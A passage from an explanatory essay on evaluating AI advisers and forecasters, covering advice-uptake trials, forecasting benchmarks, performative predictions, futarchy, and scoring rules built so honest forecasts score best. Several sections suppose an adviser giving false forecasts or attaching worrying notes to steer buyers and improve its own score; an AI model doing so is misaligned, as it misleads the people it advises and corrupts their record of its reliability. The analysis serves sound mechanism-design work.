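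This trial measures how many people recall following the advice, and the value of talking to a chatbot about problems rather than hobbies. It doesn't isolate the value of the advice. Nobody recorded what GPT-4o would have told the hobby group about their health or careers, so we don't know how many of them did those things anyway, such as taking up running or asking for a promotion. The 16-point gap is therefore not the share of people whose actions the advice changed, and it would be wrong to use it to calculate a complier effect.

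Comparing the groups by whether GPT-4o had participants' personal details raises a similar problem. With the details, reported adherence was 77.7% rather than 73.6%, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher, though still no higher than in the hobby group. Dividing the gain in well-being by the gain in adherence would credit the whole improvement to the extra 4% of participants who followed the advice, even though the details also changed what the model said to everyone else.

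### Choosing which advice people see

The pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* gave every participant advice but randomised which advice they received. In spring 2024, 400 South Korean employees divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 investment products, with a small cash bonus that depended on how their choices performed in a simulation. They then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios and could revise their own. The aggressive portfolio was riskier than the cautious one, and its expected return was 3.1 percentage points higher. Half of the participants also saw a short explanation.

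To measure uptake, the researchers placed each person's final choice on a line between the two recommended portfolios, with the cautious one at 0 and the aggressive one at 1. People who saw the aggressive advice ended up 0.37 further along than those who saw the cautious advice, with a 95% range of 0.30 to 0.43. So about 37% of the difference in advice showed up in people's choices. Adding an explanation made no reliable difference. Four out of five participants revised their portfolios, and nearly all of them moved towards the advice, but on average they went only about halfway.

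The experiment tests uptake, and its 37% corresponds to the 20% in the purchase trial. It can't show whether either recommendation was better than none, because everyone received one. Some participants might have revised their first attempt even without advice when they saw the table again. Neither group had a better ratio of expected return to risk, so which advice people received mainly affected how much risk they took. The same paper cites a 2026 field experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which savings bank customers received AI advice before a series of investment decisions with two options each. With only two options, it is at least clear whether somebody followed the advice.

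### Advice that people adapt

Sivaraman and colleagues tested three ways of giving sepsis advice to 228 critical care physicians. Each physician decided how to treat four to six complex cases, based on real patients, and saw advice on all but one, chosen at random. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment for every case, so no outcomes were missing, although an expert's rating isn't the same as a patient's survival.

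| Advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three forms of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice, though a single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). A single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid. This experiment tests both the advice, which was poor in these cases, and what physicians did with it.

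Physicians often did something between following the recommendation and ignoring it. The researchers laid out the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one side and vasopressors on the other, and called a choice adjacent if it was one step away from the recommendation. For example, a physician might accept the advice on fluids but add a vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose an adjacent treatment in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% of unaided decisions in the same cases. When it was good, they chose adjacent treatments less often than unaided physicians did. The increase with poor recommendations could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the changes under poor and good recommendations was highly significant. When the recommendation was poor, adjacent choices were far more likely to be among the best treatments than choices further away.

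A log that recorded only "followed" or "ignored" would count all the adjacent choices as ignored advice and miss much of its influence. Adjacent choices also break the assumption behind the complier effect. A single recommendation raised the share of physicians choosing exactly that treatment from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the share choosing a best-rated treatment from 47.1% to 56.3%. Dividing the 9.2-point increase in best-rated choices by 0.188, the increase in exact matches, gives a complier effect of 49 points. But the recommended treatment was among the best in only 31.8% of decisions, and physicians were not significantly more likely to switch to it when it was good, so switching to it is very unlikely to have produced a 49-point gain. If the improvement was real, much of it probably came from physicians who saw a doubtful recommendation and reconsidered. One physician wrote, "I felt like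 someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

An adviser can therefore improve decisions even when its own recommendations are worse than what people would have chosen without it. This is a good reason to keep it as an adviser, but not to let it make the decisions itself.

### Better decisions, but not clearly healthier patients

The largest of these trials took place at 16 ordinary clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) evaluated AI Consult, a tool based on a language model. The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers, who see patients on their own, to a records system with the tool and 51 to the same system without it. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

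AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. According to a summary by the medical website epocrates, clinicians chose which suggestions to adopt and patients never saw the tool. This makes it less likely that the tool affected patients other than through their care. Experts cited in the same summary judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate. Reviewers who didn't know which clinicians had the tool also found more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans among the clinicians who had it.

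The patients' results were much less clear. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with AI Consult and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The paper concludes that any benefit is probably modest.

Together, the expert reviews and the patients' results test both the advice and its uptake. The main result, like the 0.5 points in the purchase trial, is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes visits in which clinicians ignored a warning and visits in which there was nothing to correct. Uptake had been a problem with the tool's first version, which clinicians used in only about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). The version in the trial ran in the background.

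The trial was also small for an outcome this rare. If the tool really reduced the odds of failure by 23% from a base rate of 2%, the formula used for the purchases shows that detecting the effect would take about 13,000 patients per group, before any allowance for differences between clinicians. The trial had fewer than 5,000 per group. It could rule out a large benefit or a large harm, but it would probably have missed a benefit of the size it estimated.

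Two weeks may also be too short to see some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If treatment prevents a crisis when the child is five, a 14-day measure will miss it. One story can't show how often the tool helps clinicians find a hidden illness, or how often it leads them to refer a healthy child to a specialist unnecessarily. To find out, researchers would have to follow both groups of patients for much longer.

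## How can forecasts be scored when acting on them changes the outcome?

Trials of advice often need far more cases than a company has. If the adviser also makes forecasts, the company can gather evidence more easily by scoring forecasts of events it can't influence. Suppose the adviser puts the chance of a dock strike next month at 30%. The company's buyers can neither cause nor prevent the strike, so the company can score the forecast whether or not anyone followed the adviser's recommendations. A few hundred forecasts like this make a track record with no missing outcomes.

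### Questions that the advice cannot affect

A useful record needs questions written in advance, each with a date and a source that will settle the answer. It also needs other forecasters who answer the same questions, because scores depend on how hard the questions are. If p is the true probability of an event and f is the forecast, the expected Brier score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's error, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect forecaster. Someone who always gives the true probability will average 0.09 on events with a 90% chance and 0.24 on events with a 60% chance, so a score of 0.15 could be poor or excellent depending on how uncertain the events were. When two forecasters answer the same questions, the second term is the same for both, so any difference between their scores comes from error or luck.

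ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, uses two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. As Epoch AI points out, nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts, so no model can have learned them in training.

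Testing a model on past questions is quicker but less trustworthy, because the material it reads may contain the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on resolved questions, compared with 0.111 for a group of expert forecasters. Its developers acknowledged leaks in 1.65% of its search results, and the gap is small enough for a few leaked answers to matter.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments for AI bots. In early 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

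### How good AI forecasters are now

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from Cassi AI, uses several language models and searches for recent information. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026).

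The human side of this comparison is out of date because the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same limitation and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

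Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price and can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested every forecaster with enough resolved market questions and found that 442 scored worse than the price. None clearly beat it, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came close.

The Metaculus tournament compared bots and people over the same period. The median forecast of ten top bots scored 1.25 points worse than that of the ten professionals, with a 95% range from 4.87 points worse to 2.37 better. In the previous contest, in 2025, the bots were 20 points behind. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten finished above every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its professionals by mid-2027.

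An AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest lasting about four months, for the first time on 5 September 2026. AIs also came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, which adds that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. The best AI systems are now probably about as accurate as very good human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, but there is much less evidence about forecasts over several years.

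### Knowing what will happen and knowing what to do

A forecaster can make good predictions from any sign that tends to accompany an event, but an adviser has to know what would change if somebody acted differently. For example, someone looking out of a window can predict a wet afternoon from the number of people carrying umbrellas, but taking the umbrellas away wouldn't prevent the rain.

The two skills can overlap very little, as the purchase log shows. After the buyer has chosen a supplier for each of the 1,000 purchases, three hypothetical forecasters predict whether the purchase will succeed.

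| What the forecaster knows | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall success rate | 71% for every purchase | 0.206 |
| The kind of purchase | 90% for routine, 52% for unusual | 0.170 |
| The kind of purchase and how well each supplier does | 90% for routine; 60% or 50% for unusual, depending on the supplier | 0.169 |

Only the third forecaster could advise a buyer, but knowing which supplier is better improves the score by just 0.0008. The second forecaster, who doesn't know, would therefore look almost as skilled. The company would need about 9,500 purchases for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

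There is some evidence that AI systems have been worse at conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated action or event occurs. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. This is a second-hand account of older systems, and the experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement. More recently, *CivWorldBench* (2026) tested eleven language models in a simulated world. Most predicted the direction of an intervention's effect better than chance but predicted its size poorly.

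### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Unlike forecasts about strikes, forecasts about deliveries can lead buyers to act in ways that change the outcome. A self-defeating forecast causes its own failure, like the earlier warning of a late shipment that prompted a phone call to the supplier. A self-fulfilling forecast causes its own success. If a small supplier's customers all cancel their orders because the adviser predicts it will go bankrupt, it may well go bankrupt. The forecast then gets an excellent score, even if the supplier was sound beforehand.

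In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) call a forecast correct if it matches the probability of the outcome after people have reacted to the forecast. In some situations, no forecast can be correct. Their example is an epidemic in which policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%. Distancing always prevents this outcome, and without distancing it always happens, so a forecast above 50% makes the actual chance 0% and any other forecast makes it 100%.

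If the forecaster gives a number above 50%, such as 80%, policymakers order distancing and the true chance falls to zero. At any lower number, such as 20%, or at 50% itself, they do nothing and the true chance is 100%. No forecast can match the true chance, even with more data or a better model of the disease.

Real people react less abruptly, and then a correct forecast may exist but be of little use. Suppose a shipment has a 90% chance of being late if nobody phones the supplier and a 10% chance if somebody does. Suppose also that buyers are more likely to phone when the forecast is worse, so that a forecast of f leads to a call with probability f. The chance of a late delivery is then

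0.9 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f = 0.9 − 0.8f,

which equals f only when f is 50%. So the adviser is correct to say 50% for every such shipment, and its expected Brier score is 0.25, the same as for somebody who knows nothing and always says 50%. A buyer who reads this forecast doesn't learn that one phone call would remove most of the risk.

The solution is to make a separate forecast for each action. For the shipment, the forecasts are 90% without a call and 10% with one. In the epidemic, the forecaster gives a 100% chance of many infections without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Policymakers order distancing, infections stay low, and both forecasts are correct. Boeken and colleagues give the real example of climate projections, which predict temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

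This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. If people read the forecast and stay at home without waiting for an order, the number of infections without an order also depends on the forecast, and there may again be no correct answer. Boeken and colleagues prove that when an analyst knows only which things can influence which, and not how, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if a condition of this kind holds. They also mention a more modest solution from the Covid-19 pandemic, forecasting only a short time ahead, before new public-health measures could have much effect.

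### When a false forecast scores better

Even when correct conditional forecasts exist, the usual scores may reward false ones. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that also works with suppliers. One supplier succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the buyer uses whichever the adviser rates higher.

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two suppliers, whose chances of delivering successfully are 50% and 25%. An honest adviser reports those chances, so the buyer uses the better supplier. The adviser's expected Brier score is then 0.25, because a 50% chance is as unpredictable as an event can be. A dishonest adviser says 20% and 25%. The buyer now uses the worse supplier, for which the 25% forecast is accurate, and the adviser's expected score improves to 0.19. The buyer gets half as many successful deliveries and never finds out that the 20% was false, because it ordered nothing from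 that supplier.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probability. But that guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without any restriction on how decisions respond to forecasts, no ordinary scoring rule always rewards correct forecasts, except one that gives every forecast the same score. Some payments do reward honest conditional forecasts, but they require extra information or assumptions about how the decision-maker chooses.

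This affects the record even if no adviser is trying to cheat. Suppose one adviser gives correct forecasts and buyers use the 50% supplier, while another makes an honest mistake and buyers use the 25% supplier. The second adviser will tend to have the better Brier score. Metaculus could compare its bots and professionals fairly on the 99 questions that both had answered, but that doesn't work here because the advisers' own forecasts determine which questions are resolved.

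### Observing an action and imposing it

"The chance of success if the buyer follows the advice" can mean two different things. In the purchase log, purchases succeeded 84% of the time when buyers chose to follow the adviser. If the company made them follow it every time, and they had no hidden reasons for their overrides, the figure would be 75%. Researchers in causal inference write these as

P(success | follow) = 84% and P(success | do(follow)) = 75%.

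The conditional probability is the success rate among cases where the action happens for whatever reason. The causal probability is the success rate if somebody imposes the action.

If a director is thinking of handing over the ordering, scoring the adviser only on the purchases where buyers followed it would favour the wrong forecast. An adviser that forecast 84% for all of those purchases would be perfectly calibrated on average and get a better Brier score than one that forecast 75% (about 0.134 against 0.143). But if its forecasts persuaded the buyers to follow it every time, 84% would be 9 points too high, because the purchases they followed it on would include many more unusual ones.

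Conditional prediction markets can cause the same confusion. People bet on what will happen if a certain decision is made, and get their money back if it isn't. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using these markets to make decisions, a system he calls futarchy. One of his examples is a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Suppose the board knows whether the company is in trouble, but traders think the odds are even.

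| | Healthy company | Company in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good year if the chief executive stays | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of a good year if the chief executive goes | 80% | 30% |
| Chance that the board dismisses the chief executive | 10% | 80% |

Suppose dismissing the chief executive always raises a company's chance of a good year by 10 percentage points. Among 100 healthy companies and 100 in trouble, boards would dismiss 90 chief executives. A good year would follow at 32 of those 90 companies (36%) and at 67 of the 110 that kept their chief executives (61%). Well-informed traders would therefore price a good year at 36 cents in the dollar if the chief executive goes and 61 cents if the chief executive stays. A board that followed these prices would keep its chief executive, even though dismissal would raise the chance of a good year from 45% to 55%.

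The blogger Dynomight makes this criticism in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, arguing that even a market with perfect conditional probabilities gives the wrong quantity. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made a similar case in 2015, using a presidential election as an example. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that futarchy rests on a confusion between markets that only predict events and markets that help cause them. If so, the good record of ordinary prediction markets is little evidence of how well markets would work for choosing between policies.

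Hanson accepts that the problem exists. He calls it "decision selection bias" in his slides for a talk, *Conditional Markets*, and discusses it again in *Decision Selection Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. But in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to Dynomight, he offers two practical solutions. One is to announce when the decision will be made, so that traders can use the latest information just before it. If traders in the example knew which companies were in trouble, the prices for each kind of company would show the 10-point benefit of dismissal. The other solution is to make some decisions at random and base the prices on those. A coin toss doesn't depend on the state of the company, so the prices would be 55 and 45 cents.

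Both solutions are sound in principle, but the first fails if the board still knows something that traders don't, just as buyers may know something that isn't in the log. The second requires a board willing to dismiss a chief executive on a coin toss.

AI forecasters might get round the problem by considering many more possibilities. According to Astral Codex Ten, experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested asking for forecasts under every combination of the relevant conditions, such as whether there is a war or a recession. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for a machine. The blog says that at least one company tries something like this, but that nobody has studied how well it works. Like weighting the purchase log, this method can correct only for conditions that somebody thought to include.

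### Central banks and interest rates that never happened

Central banks have long made forecasts that assume actions they may not take. Staff at the US Federal Reserve prepare a forecast, the Greenbook, that assumes a path for the interest rate that policymakers control, often with no change. The Bank of England has published forecasts that assume a constant rate. Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, note that staff may not want to predict what their own policymakers will decide.

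Economists call a forecast efficient if nothing the forecaster knew at the time could have predicted its error. For example, if high forecasts of inflation usually turn out to be too high, the forecaster should have lowered them. Economists usually test for efficiency by looking for such patterns in a long series of past errors.

A conditional forecast can fail that test even if the staff did everything right. Suppose they forecast 3% inflation if the interest rate stays at 4%, but they expect policymakers to raise it to 5%, which would reduce inflation to 2.5%. If that happens, the forecast looks half a point too high. Faust and Wright therefore add a term for the assumption about interest rates:

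forecast error = effect of facts known at the time + Σ β × (assumed rate − expected rate) + chance.

Here β is how much a one-point difference in the interest rate changes the forecast, and Σ sums over the quarters covered. In the example, β is −0.5 and the assumed rate is one point below the expected rate, so this term accounts for the whole half-point error. The forecast is inefficient only if facts known at the time still predict the error after this adjustment.

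Central banks didn't publish the interest rates they expected, so Faust and Wright ran two versions of the test. In one, they assumed that the banks expected the same rates as financial markets did, and took those expectations from futures prices. In the other, they used the rates that followed, with a statistical correction for the fact that nobody knew these in advance. They applied both to 85 Greenbook forecasts from 1988 to 1999 and 22 Bank of England forecasts from 1998 to 2003, at horizons of up to four quarters.

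The first version found evidence of inefficiency in both banks' forecasts. Allowing for the interest-rate assumption sometimes strengthened that evidence, because it removed noise from the errors. For US growth three quarters ahead, the p-value in one test fell from 0.11 to 0.01. But the adjustment could also make the inefficiency look less important. In the corresponding test for US inflation, facts known at the time seemed to account for about 26% of the squared error before the adjustment but only 3% after it.

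The second version produced much less evidence against the forecasts. It produced some evidence against the Greenbook's growth forecasts for the current and next quarters, weak evidence against its inflation forecasts, and none against the Bank of England's forecasts. The test had only 22 forecasts from the Bank of England, so it could easily have missed a real problem. The banks and the markets may also have expected different interest rates, which would make the first version's results unreliable.

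An unconditional forecast is easier to judge because it is the bank's best guess about what will happen, including what the bank itself will do, so anyone can compare it directly with the outcome. To judge a conditional forecast, an analyst must also estimate what rates the bank expected and how much their difference from the assumed rates mattered. Faust and Wright conclude that even substantial inefficiency may be hard to detect, and they question whether a central bank should rely mainly on conditional forecasts, especially if it publishes them to help the public monitor its work.

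Some faults in a forecast can be found without knowing the outcome. Faust and Wright cite other economists who noticed that the Bank of England's forecasts, which assumed a constant interest rate, tended to show inflation returning to its target within two years. Taken literally, these forecasts meant that policymakers never expected to need a rate change to reach their target, but they changed the rate often.

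The company could likewise ask its adviser for an unconditional forecast as well as one for each supplier. If the adviser gives the recommended supplier a 60% chance of success on an unusual purchase and the other supplier 50%, and expects the buyer to follow the advice 20% of the time, its unconditional forecast should be 52%. The company can check that the numbers agree before it places the order, and it can score the unconditional forecast whichever supplier the buyer uses. However, an adviser that put the same two suppliers at 40% and 55% would also forecast 52%, so it would get the same score on that forecast while recommending the wrong supplier.

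## Which scoring rules give the adviser no reason to mislead?

If the company pays the adviser's developer based on forecast accuracy, it needs a score under which the adviser does best by giving its true estimate for each supplier. The Brier score doesn't achieve this when the company can score only the supplier it used, because a false forecast can steer buyers to a supplier whose deliveries are easier to predict. Paying only for improvements on an earlier forecast gives the adviser a different reason to steer buyers, even though easy predictions would then earn nothing.

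### Solar or wind

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind energy. It has forecasts from a prediction market and lets one last expert change them. It will then invest in whichever source has the better final forecast.

| | Market's forecast of a profit | Expert's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2/3 | 1/3 |
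| Wind | 2/5 | 2/5 |

The score in this example is 1 minus twice the Brier score, so higher is better. The expert receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's, but only for the chosen investment. Correcting a forecast from f to the true probability p earns 2(f − p)² on average. This is 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9 for solar and 0 for wind, because the old wind forecast is already correct.

If the expert is honest, the company sees that wind is better and invests in it. The expert has saved the company from a mistake but expects a score of zero, because the improved forecast was for solar and nobody will test it. If the expert instead claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar and the expert expects a score of 2/9. The company's chance of a profit falls from 40% to 33%.

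The expert gains by steering the company towards the option the market misjudged most, however bad that option is. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, an earlier paper by Chen, Kash and colleagues, makes the same point with a hiring example. The market gives one software developer a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and another an 80% chance. An expert who thinks the first figure should be 70% can profit from that belief only if the manager hires the weaker developer, so the expert has a reason to understate the stronger developer's chances.

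### Every action needs some chance

Chen and colleagues prove that no score can remove this problem if the company always takes the action with the best forecast. They consider a score together with a decision rule, which turns forecasts into a probability of taking each action. They call the pair strictly proper if an expert's expected score is highest only when the expert reports their actual beliefs about every action, and if that expected score doesn't depend on how likely the company is to take each action. They show that the decision rule in a strictly proper pair must give every action some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are.

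The proof supposes that some forecast leaves solar with no chance of being chosen. Two experts might agree about wind but disagree about solar. The company will never see how solar turns out, so solar's results can't affect either expert's score, and any given report has the same expected score for both. The report that is best for one is therefore best for the other. But under a strictly proper pair, each expert's only best report would be their own beliefs. Their beliefs differ, so the pair can't be strictly proper.

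As a technical exception, a few special forecasts may rule out an action when there is only one expert. Chen and colleagues think this exception is unlikely to be useful, because a tiny change to any such forecast can make the action possible again.

### Dividing by the probability

Giving every action a chance isn't enough by itself, since the expert still gains by making the favoured action more likely. The company must also divide the score by the probability of the action it took. If φₐ is the probability of action a, and sₐ is the expected ordinary score for the forecast about that action, the expert expects

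Σ φₐ × (sₐ / φₐ) = Σ sₐ.

Inverse probability weighting divides the score for the chosen action's forecast by the probability that the company would choose that action. The probabilities cancel in expectation, so the expert expects the same total as if the company had tried every action and scored every forecast. The expert therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice.

Suppose the energy company takes the option with the better final forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. A false forecast of zero for wind makes that forecast's score worse by 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32 on average.

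| How the company chooses and scores | Honest expert expects | Expert who disparages wind expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better forecast, ordinary score | 0 | 0.22 |
| 90% and 10%, ordinary score | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 90% and 10%, score divided by the probability | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will concentrate on those. If the assistant might mark any question, and divides the mark by the chance of picking that question, students have no reason to neglect any.

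Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) point out in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that the expert doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance, only to trust that every action has some chance of being chosen. They also show how to run the scheme as a market in which people buy securities. If the company had a 10% chance of choosing solar and does choose it, a winning solar security pays $10 instead of the usual $1.

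### The price of honesty

The decision-maker must sometimes take an action that is worse according to the forecasts. In the energy example, a 10% chance of choosing solar reduces the company's chance of a profit from 40% to 39.3%. That reduction may be worth accepting to get honest forecasts, but few hospitals would accept even a small chance of giving a patient a treatment they expected to be fatal. The expert may also doubt the company's promise, because once the company learns that solar is worse, it has a strong reason to ignore the lottery. An expert who expects this is in the situation described in the first row of the table.

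Making the bad action rarer reduces this cost but makes the scores larger. Suppose each point is worth $1,000 and the company chooses solar with a 1% probability. The honest expert receives nothing 99 times out of 100. The other time, the expert receives about $67,000 if solar makes a loss, or pays $67,000 if it makes a profit. The average payment is still $222, and the proof assumes that experts care only about this average, but many honest people would refuse such a contract. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* shows that the company's largest possible payment grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

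### A weighted score for the purchase log

We can apply the same correction to the purchase log. Suppose the adviser claimed that the recommended supplier had a 90% chance of success for every routine purchase and an 80% chance for every unusual one. The first claim matches the log, but the second is 20 percentage points too high.

In the 400 routine purchases where buyers followed the advice, there were 360 successes and 40 failures, so the squared errors add up to 360 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81 = 36. In the 100 unusual ones they add up to 60 × 0.04 + 40 × 0.64 = 28. The Brier score over the followed purchases is (36 + 28)/500 = 0.128. Weighting these purchases to represent all 1,000 gives

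(36/0.8 + 28/0.2)/1,000 = (45 + 140)/1,000 = 0.185.

The next table compares the adviser with three others that made different forecasts for the same recommendations.

| Forecast for the recommended supplier | Followed purchases only | Weighted to all purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% routine, 80% unusual | 0.128 | 0.185 |
| 90% routine, 60% unusual | 0.120 | 0.165 |
| 84% for every purchase | 0.134 | 0.196 |
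| 75% for every purchase | 0.143 | 0.188 |

Before weighting, the exaggeration worsens the adviser's score by only 0.008, because buyers ignored most of its advice on unusual purchases. After weighting, it worsens the score by 0.020, and the adviser scores hardly better than somebody who says 75% every time. Weighting also reverses the order of the last two rows, so the forecast that is right for the company as a whole now scores better than the one that is right only for the purchases where buyers followed the advice.

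However, the theorem applies to probabilities that the decision-maker sets, but the 0.8 and 0.2 in the log are estimated from what buyers did. If buyers had hidden reasons for their overrides, the weighted score can be wrong in the same way as the weighted success rate. The adviser could also influence which purchases count. Suppose it attached worrying notes to the unusual orders it privately expected to fail, and buyers avoided the recommended supplier for those. If 80% of the remaining followed orders then succeeded, the adviser's exaggerated claim would look exactly right, and its weighted score would improve to 0.125.

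So the weighted score is a better measure of past forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee that the adviser can expect its best score by being honest. To guarantee that, the company would have to decide at least some of its orders by lot after the adviser had made its forecasts, and use the known probabilities to score those orders.

### A share in the outcome

The company could instead offer the adviser a percentage of the profit and ask which investment to make, as Chen and colleagues suggest for a single expert. The adviser then does best by recommending the investment with the highest expected profit, and the company can follow the recommendation every time.

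Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, besides the best action, a company can learn only that action's expected value this way. Suppose the company sells the adviser shares that each pay $1 if the delivery succeeds. The first share costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1. An adviser that gives the recommended supplier a 60% chance of success will buy until the price reaches 60 cents, so the number of shares it buys reveals its forecast. It expects a profit of $17.70. If it recommended the supplier with a 50% chance, it would buy 50 shares and expect a profit of only $12.25. It therefore has a reason both to recommend the better supplier and to buy the number of shares that matches its forecast.

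The company can't use this method to learn how late a failed delivery is likely to be, or the chance that the supplier the adviser didn't recommend would succeed. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that rewarding accuracy about anything beyond the expected value would spoil the recommendation, because the adviser would favour actions with predictable results. If the company used a Brier score, where lower is better, the adviser could get a perfect 0 by recommending a supplier that is certain to fail and forecasting a 0% chance of success. An honest forecast for the 60% supplier would score 0.24 on average.

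They also show that advisers must not hold a stake that pays off if the purchase goes badly. If the company consults several advisers, it can't pay each according to how much its information changed the decision, so even an adviser whose information turns out to be useless can expect a profit.

These results assume that the company follows the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer allow the company to have private knowledge by asking the adviser for a complete plan, such as "use the first supplier unless you have heard about a strike". This works only if the adviser can list everything the company might know and the company then keeps to the plan.

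When buyers are free to ignore the advice, giving the adviser a share in every purchase rewards it for recommending a supplier that buyers will accept. In the earlier example, the adviser would recommend the third supplier because buyers accept it more readily, even though another supplier is more likely to succeed.

Paying out only when buyers follow the advice would be worse. Suppose buyers would accept a familiar supplier 80% of the time, although it succeeds only 45% of the time. An adviser with a free $1 share would expect 0.8 × 45 = 36 cents from recommending it, but only 0.2 × 60 = 12 cents from recommending the best supplier. The adviser would expect to earn three times as much by giving advice that was worse than none, since the buyers' usual supplier succeeds 50% of the time.

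Della Penna (2026) shows in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that a company can score a recommendation whether or not anyone follows it, as long as it has evidence about every option and the adviser's report can't affect that evidence. A test order placed with both suppliers would be enough, but one ordinary purchase would only show how the chosen supplier performed.

### An adviser with something to gain

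An adviser may also care which action the decision-maker takes. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback if she rents it, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

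Boutilier's solution is to choose a payment that forms a proper score when added to the forecaster's private benefit. If the kickback is $50, the mayor pays $50 less whenever she rents the hall. Her problem is easier than choosing a supplier, because she will find out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony. But she needs to know the size of the kickback. If she knows it only roughly, the forecaster may still lie, though Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecast can stray from the truth and how much the mayor can lose.

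Della Penna adds the danger that an adviser's report influences the person who judges the result. An inspector who has read the adviser's praise for a supplier may pass a doubtful delivery. Let ε be the most that the report, or the inspector's own bias, can change the probability of any verdict, L the difference between the highest and lowest payment, and D the most the adviser could gain from influencing the decision. Honesty remains the best policy if, with an unbiased inspector, it would earn more than any lie by at least a little over

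D + 2Lε.

If payments range from $0 to $10 and ε is 1%, the second term is 20 cents. Paying ten times as much can outweigh a fixed kickback, but it doesn't help with the inspector, because L also becomes ten times as large.

### Two advisers in competition

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes a way to get honest forecasts without using a lottery or asking the decision-maker to value every outcome. The company asks two advisers for forecasts about each supplier and pays each one its own score minus the other's. With more than two advisers, each gets its own score minus the average of the others', so the payments add up to zero in both cases. If an adviser steers the company to a more predictable supplier, the rival's score rises too, and the benefit cancels out.

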